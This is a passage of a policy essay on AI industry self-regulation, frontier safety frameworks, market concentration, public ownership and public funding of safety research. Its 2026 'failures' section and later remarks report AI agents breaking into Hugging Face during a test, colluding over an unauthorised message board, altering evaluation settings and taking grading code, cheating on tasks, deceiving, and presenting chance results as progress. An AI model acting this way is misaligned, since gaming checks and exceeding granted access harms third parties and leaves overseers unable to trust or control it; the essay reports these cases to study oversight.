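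INPO also had the backing of the federal nuclear regulator, the NRC. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO itself had no legal authority over the companies, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a summary of an audit for Congress. GAO's auditors found in 1991 that the NRC could read INPO's reports but still carried out its own inspections. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

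Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. That conclusion is harder to test than the effect of Responsible Care, because every American nuclear plant belonged to INPO and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Together, INPO and the NRC seem to have reduced the risk, but nobody knows how much INPO would have reduced it alone.

Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in one way that helps self-regulation. It consists of a few companies, and a disaster at any of them would probably bring public anger and new laws for all. But the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants mostly had their own territories, and regulators set their prices, so a careless company could not take its neighbour's customers. AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents.

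### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a good example of a frontier safety framework. One danger it covers is that a model could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The process for this danger is roughly as follows.

1. The company defines a capability threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
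2. Staff test whether the model can do this.
3. If it can, or if they cannot rule it out, the company applies safeguards. These include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, limits on who can avoid those blocks, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights.
4. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.
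5. The chief executive and the same officer can propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive has made it. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Outside experts have to review a risk report if the trust asks for it, or if the company both has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits from the public version of the report information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its own procedures.

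Testing is the weakest part of the process. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but another company could have read the same results as a reason to do nothing. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also saw that its earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

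### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to security strong enough to keep hostile governments from stealing its models, and now only recommends such security for the whole industry.

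Anthropic's explanation closely matches the payoff table. The company argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the strictest security might be impossible without government help.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the promise always had an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

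Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that nobody would keep. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and its new risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. Even that disclosure depends largely on Anthropic, which sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

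Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July. Self-regulation can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature could, which is an advantage while experts are still learning how to test AI. But it also lets a company drop a rule just when following it becomes expensive.

Frameworks have still had some benefits. Anthropic says its framework forced it to develop better methods of blocking dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks, following the companies' voluntary example.

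### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

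Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

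The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Unlike Responsible Care, the forum does not seem to have attracted the worst performers. But its members included the largest and best-known developers, which had the most to lose from a bad reputation and might have scored well without joining.

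All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit the scores it reports for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government.

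A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had made only one commitment to report publicly, and they had good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some did not mainly build models, so parts of the list hardly applied to them. But Wang and colleagues also scored generously, giving points for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Their most important finding is that nobody had created a way to monitor the commitments, so for many of them the public could not tell whether a company had quietly kept its word or done nothing.

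### Restraint in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported problems with deception and with keeping the model within its authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company gave up the income from a product that was nearly ready. However, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only a month after the planned release.

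Anthropic went further that month by delaying the start of training for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

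The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Lifland was more impressed by another experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better AI. He estimated that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait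 would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates cover only the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the decision could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. But on these figures, slowing down alone seems unattractive, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of a lead of only a few months while the rest of the world gains two or three days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary changes of pace, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

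Both companies also began to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

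These arrangements address a weakness that Amodei had conceded in September. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded assessor can notice what a company has left out. In some respects the assessors are more open than INPO, whose reports are confidential. But a bad INPO report can raise a plant's insurance costs or reach a regulator with the power to close it, while an AI company that receives a bad report can publish a reply and continue as before.

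### Failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

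OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and obtained private grading code. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months the models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

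The break-in is especially damaging to the case for self-regulation because it happened during a test. A frontier safety framework depends on the company being able to examine a dangerous model safely before deciding what to do with it. This test harmed another company, which had no part in OpenAI's decisions and no way to check OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the message board if its agents had attacked nobody outside the company. However, the public knows a good deal about the incident because of METR's investigation, and OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra two months later may show that the company had learned from the break-in.

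Safety also varies greatly between models. In early December the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
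| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four companies have published safety frameworks, but their models' cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%. A customer or legislator who knew only that a company had a framework would learn very little about how its models behave. King and Lenox warned of a similar "smoke screen" in the chemical industry, where a shared code made good and bad companies look alike. Cheating on a test task is much less serious than causing a catastrophe, however, and other scenarios might produce a different ranking.

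The gap between Google's two models is also larger than the gap between most of the companies, so a good result for a company's best model doesn't mean its other models will do well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, yet the company had the lowest cheating rate in December. Its newest model may well be better. A company can also make a well-behaved product and still run its internal experiments carelessly, and Gray Swan's figures do not measure how those experiments are run.

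### When self-regulation binds

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules. AI companies now have some outside evaluation and plenty of discussion, but much less discipline, because a company that ignores its own promises mainly risks bad publicity, resignations and, in the few places that regulate frameworks, legal penalties.

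The threat of law seems to affect how much companies are willing to promise. When Anthropic explained its weaker policy in February 2026, it listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among the reasons, along with the ambiguity of its tests and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. By contrast, when the nuclear companies founded INPO, a regulator could already close their plants.

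Defenders of self-regulation can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in the autumn of 2026 although no act of Congress required it, which is good evidence that some companies will give up money for safety. But they did so after the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and the break-in had frightened much of the industry. Conscience, fear of an accident and fear of the government could all have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

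Another reply is that ordinary liability can supply the missing penalty, though it works badly for the worst outcomes. In the payoff table it makes no difference whether a company pays a fine or damages, and the prospect of paying for one another's accidents did a great deal to discipline the nuclear industry. But Congress, not the companies, created that shared liability. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets, and no court can compensate the victims if the disaster kills most of them.

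Companies may even need the government's help to agree on limits. The antitrust rules that limited Responsible Care could also make AI companies wary of agreeing to slow down or of punishing a competitor that did not. A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove this difficulty and keep less careful companies from gaining an advantage by going faster.

Some AI company leaders have reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Lifland thinks letting the government block dangerous models would cause "many huge problems", but would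 still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Stigler's theory is a reason to be suspicious when a leading company asks for regulation, because expensive rules can keep out smaller rivals. But the case for legal backing does not depend on Anthropic's motives. The nuclear industry's scheme, the strongest of these examples, always had legal backing. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. On the evidence so far, AI companies can police themselves when precautions are cheap, visible or good for business. They are unlikely to keep up precautions for long if doing so puts them behind a competitor, unless the law binds the competitor too.

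## How a few companies could monopolise advanced AI

Even if AI companies kept every safety promise, they would still decide for everyone else what advanced AI does and who may use it. Customers can punish a bad decision only if they can switch to another company, and the position under study relies on competition to give them that choice. No company yet has a strict monopoly, but a handful share the market, and their unelected chief executives are hardly more accountable to the public than a monopolist's would be.

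Buying shares gives outsiders little say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for investors, explains that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. This structure protects Anthropic's mission from investors who care only about profit, but it also shuts out everyone else. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

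### Why size is an advantage

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the average cost per task falls as use grows. Suppose training costs $10 billion, the low end of what Belfield expected for the largest runs, and each task then uses $1 of computing power (an invented figure).

| Tasks sold before the model is obsolete | Training cost per task | Running cost per task | Average cost |
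|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 10 billion | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 100 billion | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 |

If a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per task to run, a newcomer that sells a billion tasks has to charge $11 per task to break even. A company that sells a hundred times as many could charge $2 per task and make a profit of $90 billion, enough to train nine more models.

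The price of entry has risen quickly. In 2023, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, put a competitive training run at upwards of $100 million, a hundredth of the figure in the example. Schneier and Sanders add that a model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A newcomer therefore has little time to find customers before it must pay for training again. The leaders can't earn money from an old model for long either.

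Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, or more than $2 for every dollar. Higher prices and more efficient software may explain part of the improvement.

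Money alone isn't enough to enter the market, because chips and data centres are scarce and the leading companies book them years ahead. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic contracts for computing power and equipment, and Anthropic must pay for 70% of that whether it uses the capacity or not. A start-up has to find unreserved capacity, and will probably have to rent it from a competitor or a competitor's backer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled 67% of the cloud computing market, according to Arab News' *Governing AI for the public interest*. Schneier and Sanders argued in 2023 that funding start-ups would not break up the oligopoly, because the start-ups would spend the money on the large companies' computers and the large companies often ended up buying the start-ups.

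Safety rules can add to these barriers. If tests and security cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with sales of $200 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on them, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.2% of what it earned in that one quarter. But a threshold based on training computation, like the one the European Union uses for systemic risk, exempts most small companies. A newcomer that can pay $10 billion for a training run can also afford $20 million for safety, so rules with such a threshold add little to the existing barriers at the frontier.

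### How AI research could widen a lead

An AI company can use its own product to improve its next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which few universities could match.

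The agents are much worse at having new ideas. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, reported a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The group gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and cut them off from the internet (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the published method, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

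OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the extra time the model's method took. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and presented the result as progress. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training did better but still fell short of it.

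This is one test of one kind of invention, and Owen and Bye expect progress to continue quickly. AI can also speed up research a good deal before it invents anything, by taking over the coding and monitoring that take up much of a researcher's time. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest rate that people sustained without much help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached that point, based on an investigation her METR colleagues carried out inside the company. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

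Faster research would make a short lead matter more, even if the lead did not get any longer. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and each does research ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. The second company still reaches each stage three months after the first. But in those three months the leader now makes as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years, so its systems are much further ahead of its rival's than before.

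Whether a three-month lead is long enough to create a monopoly depends on how the leader uses it. The leader could spend its extra profits on chips that its rival then cannot get, or sabotage the rival's work. But researchers change jobs and ideas leak, which helps the rival catch up. Nobody has seen this process run far enough to know which effect is stronger.

### Models that never go on sale

Safety worries could keep the best models off the market. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside and around the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests have found these difficult or impossible to control. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want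 to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

The companies could then sell products that draw on a model without selling access to the model itself. If a company used an unreleased model to prove a mathematical theorem, for example, outsiders could read the proof but could not use the model on their own problems. A company might likewise design drugs itself instead of renting its AI to drug companies, and so extend its advantage into one industry after another. Competitors would also lose the chance to learn from the model's answers or train their own systems on them.

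The effect on competition is the same even if such a company is acting entirely from caution. Models used only internally can still be dangerous. Unreleased models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use also gives executives exclusive access, which could help them seize power.

Cotra's earlier proposal, that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, would prevent a secret advantage, but it would force them to release even models their own staff consider unsafe. Requiring companies to report what their internal models can do would avoid this problem, although outsiders still couldn't use the models.

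### What keeps the market open

For now, the leading companies are close together. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, and that Google was the closest it had been to them since February. Customers also switch when they are unhappy. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. He blamed the slowdown partly on several unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI.

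Competition pushes prices down. Schneier and Sanders call the best models "basically commodities", because the models perform so similarly that no seller can charge much more than the others. Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind the best. Customers can run the larger ones on rented servers and the smaller ones on a laptop.

However, low prices may not last. In the cost example, two companies with 50 billion tasks each have an average cost of $1.20. Either can cut its price to win customers and still cover the cost of running each task, as long as it charges more than $1. But below $1.20, neither recovers its training costs. A price war is good for customers until the weaker company runs out of money, which leaves them with one fewer seller to choose from.

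Open-weight models offer a different protection, because no seller can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best of them were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. That is close enough to limit what companies can charge for most office work. But open models would be a much weaker check on power if AI speeds up research, because at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress. New open models also depend on companies that can afford to train them and are willing to give them away, and those companies may stop releasing them.

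The evidence therefore supports the claim that no single company has monopolised AI, but it gives little assurance that this will remain true over the next few years. It also does not answer the political objection, because the close competitors are all large private companies with similar interests in how governments treat them.

### Competition law and open weights

American competition law forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, such as exclusive contracts that lock out rivals, and lets the government challenge mergers. These powers could stop a leading AI company from buying its closest competitor, or from securing chips merely to keep them from others. But the law does not forbid gaining a monopoly by having the best product, which is how self-improving AI would probably create one.

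The law may be most useful against companies that own both data centres and AI models. *The national security case for public AI* compares them to railways that owned coal mines. A critical commentary on the proposal explains that such a railway could refuse to carry a rival's coal, or charge ruinous prices to do so, so keeping the coal industry competitive depended on preventing this. The same principle would require cloud companies either to separate the two businesses or to serve competing developers on equal terms.

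Courts work slowly. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. An AI company could develop many generations of models in that time. Splitting up a leading developer might also make AI more dangerous, because it would add another competitor to the race and give more companies copies of the same powerful model. Companies sometimes argue that the United States needs its largest technology companies to beat China. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, replies that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive.

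A government could instead encourage open weights, but open models are easier to misuse. A company can block dangerous requests to a model it runs on its own computers, but people who download a model can train it to ignore its safeguards. If open models stay six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, restricting a model like Mythos gives defenders about half a year before criminals can get something similar for free. A shorter gap would help competition but give hospitals with old software less time to protect themselves.

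One compromise is to publish a model's weights only after testing it and giving defenders time to prepare. This would preserve cheap alternatives for most uses, but it wouldn't reduce the power of whoever has the newest model, because the published models would always be older.

### A publicly built model

Schneier and Sanders proposed in 2023 that the government should build AI itself and compete with the companies. Federal agencies would employ the experts and develop models for anyone to use. The government would not need to make chips, own data centres or write applications. Small businesses and charities could build on the public model without depending on a company that might raise its prices or start competing with them.

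They accepted that political constraints and the lack of competition might make such a model worse, but thought wider access would be worth it. They also thought open-source projects had shown that private companies were not always the most innovative. They considered a cheaper plan, in which the government would license a private model, but rejected it because the public would not see or control how the company had trained it.

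At that time, a congressional task force had just recommended spending $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI research, enough for as many as 26 leading training runs at $100 million each. The same sum would now cover about a quarter of the $10 billion run in the cost example. A government could still find the money, but it would have to do so for every new generation of AI while bidding for the same scarce chips and researchers.

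A public model will therefore probably trail the most advanced models, but it could still be valuable. Schools and health services could use it for routine work, and officials could fall back on it if a company cut them off. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has published a proposal for a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier argues that Canada should not depend for essential services on American companies that are subject to American law and increasingly bow to President Trump.

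Ministers might try to slant a public model's answers, but its users could compare them with those of private models. A public option is therefore much less dangerous than state control of the whole industry. But because it leaves private companies in place, it does little to restrain one that has pulled far ahead.

Schneier and Sanders later proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they failed financially, with public utilities running the data centres much as they run water systems. But Anthropic's accounts now make its failure look less likely. Tully reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, although it has promised to spend far more than it currently earns.

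### The case for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a stake in the largest AI companies without waiting for them to fail. His office set out his bill in June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund, which would start with shares worth an estimated $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American a little over $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, so that it could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Large companies would also have to separate their AI businesses from the rest.

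Newsday (2026) reported that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. That threshold would cover many companies that could never afford to train a frontier model, so "largest" is a loose description. The bill might also give the commission less control than its supporters expect. If Anthropic's founders kept their special share, the commission would get half of the remaining votes, or only about a quarter of the total, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

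Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. He presumably does not expect a stake of that size to restrain the company much. The article also reports that Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather governments influence AI companies as they do airlines and drug makers, which must follow safety rules but stay privately owned.

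On the left, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for taking more than half. It adds that executives who predict their products will destroy livelihoods can hardly call public ownership unfair. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also published in Jacobin, calls AI a weapon that employers use to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and argues that a change of owner would not alter that.

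The best argument for government ownership concerns political power more than money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first developer of human-level AI could improve it so fast that nobody could catch up. That developer might become, in effect, a world government. If it were a company, power would lie with the chief executive, or at best with a board and the largest shareholders. Company boards were not designed to restrain political power and have not been tested at it, whereas democratic governments have a long, if imperfect, record of doing so.

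On this view a regulator would not be enough, because it can control a company only while the regulator is stronger. Even before a company outgrew its regulator, the political influence that Baig and Annett fear could let companies weaken the rules. Ackerman's description of AI as a weapon of mass destruction leads to the same conclusion, since no democracy would let shareholders own a nuclear arsenal. Forethought also expects a government to step in anyway if a private project came close to such power, and expects a hasty takeover to be worse than a planned one.

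This is a serious argument, but it depends on a sudden and enormous lead. Forethought tentatively concludes that the possibility of such a lead makes a government project more desirable, but does not judge whether the project is desirable overall.

One objection to nationalisation is that it would transfer a monopoly to the state instead of ending it. Forethought itself accepts that a government can take control of a company that grows too powerful, but that a government project faces no such check at home. The public cannot vote out the companies' owners, but if the state merged the companies, control would pass to a single owner that might use AI to avoid being voted out.

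Senator Sanders's bill avoids the most extreme version of this, because the companies would remain separate. But one commission would be a major shareholder in all of them, which would give them less reason to compete. This could be good for safety, because the commission could press every company to keep to the same pace, which in Gan's model helps far more than one company slowing down alone. However, it could also press every company to make its AI give the same answers about an election. Much would depend on whether a president could dismiss the commission's members.

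The annual payment would also discourage caution. Households that received $1,000 a year from AI profits would lose money if the commission slowed the industry down, and they would complain to politicians. Protecting the dividend and protecting safety could require opposite shareholder votes.

Nationalising AI companies would have limited effect outside the country that did it. Khanna points out that a government can fence off a reactor and guard its uranium, but AI know-how has already spread to thousands of researchers, and freely downloadable models have crossed borders. Those models would remain available even if the US government owned American AI companies. American ownership would also do little to reassure Canadians, who would then depend directly on the US government, whose influence over the companies Schneier already fears.

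Forethought proposes an AI project that several democracies own together, with fixed shares of the votes and an agreement to renegotiate after some years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But Forethought concedes that outsiders would find such a coalition harder to restrain than a single country. It would have more military power than any one member and might control the whole supply of advanced chips, so the countries left out would have almost nothing to bargain with.

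## Public funding of safety research

Whoever owns frontier AI will need ways of controlling it that nobody has worked out yet. Under the position studied here, the state would pay for research into these methods and otherwise leave the companies alone. The economic case for public funding is the soundest part of this position, and many supporters of strict regulation accept it too.

### Why companies pay for too little

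Suppose a company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. If it publishes the method, its competitors can use it without paying. If it keeps the method secret, only its own models become safer, and the public is still exposed to other companies' models. Either way, the company collects only a small part of what the discovery is worth. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid.

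In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until one more loaf is worth no more to them than its price. But everyone shares the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Let *q* be the amount of research, *b*ᵢ(*q*) the benefit that user *i* gets from a little more of it, and *c*(*q*) the cost of that little more. Society should keep paying until

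*b*₁(*q*) + *b*₂(*q*) + … + *b*ₙ(*q*) = *c*(*q*)

In an invented example, research on lie detection comes in blocks that cost $10 million each. Five AI companies would benefit, and so would banks, hospitals and everyone else who relies on the companies' models. The table gives the value of each block in millions of dollars.

| Block | To each company | To all five companies | To everyone else | Total |
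|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

No company would buy even the first block on its own, because the block costs $10 million and is worth only $8 million to that company. Yet the block is worth $140 million in total. By Samuelson's rule, society should buy four blocks, because the fifth is worth less than it costs.

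The companies could pool their money, as some did in 2023 when the Frontier Model Forum set up a fund for outside safety research with a little over $10 million. But in the example they would stop after two blocks, because the third is worth only $5 million to them. They might fund fewer than two, because if four companies split the cost of the first block, the fifth gets $8 million of benefit without paying, so each company would prefer to let the other four pay.

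Samuelson recognized that his rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the figures in the table. People would understate how much they value the research if the government charged them according to their answers, and exaggerate if it charged them nothing. A real funding agency has to guess, and might buy one block or ten. The argument therefore shows that a well-informed government could improve on the market, but Demsetz would rightly ask for evidence about the governments we have.

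### What companies fund anyway

AI companies do a lot of safety research when it improves their products. Customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts, flatters them or obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits and scandals, so they work on blocking requests for help with weapons.

AI companies have less reason to pay for work that mostly benefits other people or takes a long time to become useful. This includes preparing hospitals for AI-assisted attacks, studying how systems far more capable than today's might behave, and devising tests that could make a company's own model look bad. Another neglected area is mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. An early version of the web page for *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the British government agency ARIA, said that "very little R&D effort" had gone into methods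 that give numerical safety guarantees.

DIGIT quotes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He is hardly neutral, since his agency funds alignment research, but the incentives also support his claim.

The free-rider argument does not fully explain how AI companies behave. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into a research fund run by the British government, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, although its competitors can use the results. Anthropic sponsored and published two of the most informative recent studies of how safety research works. Some of this support comes from conviction, and some of it probably helps with recruitment and goodwill. The funding gap is therefore smaller than it would be if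 companies were purely selfish, but £5.6 million is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

### Protective technology first

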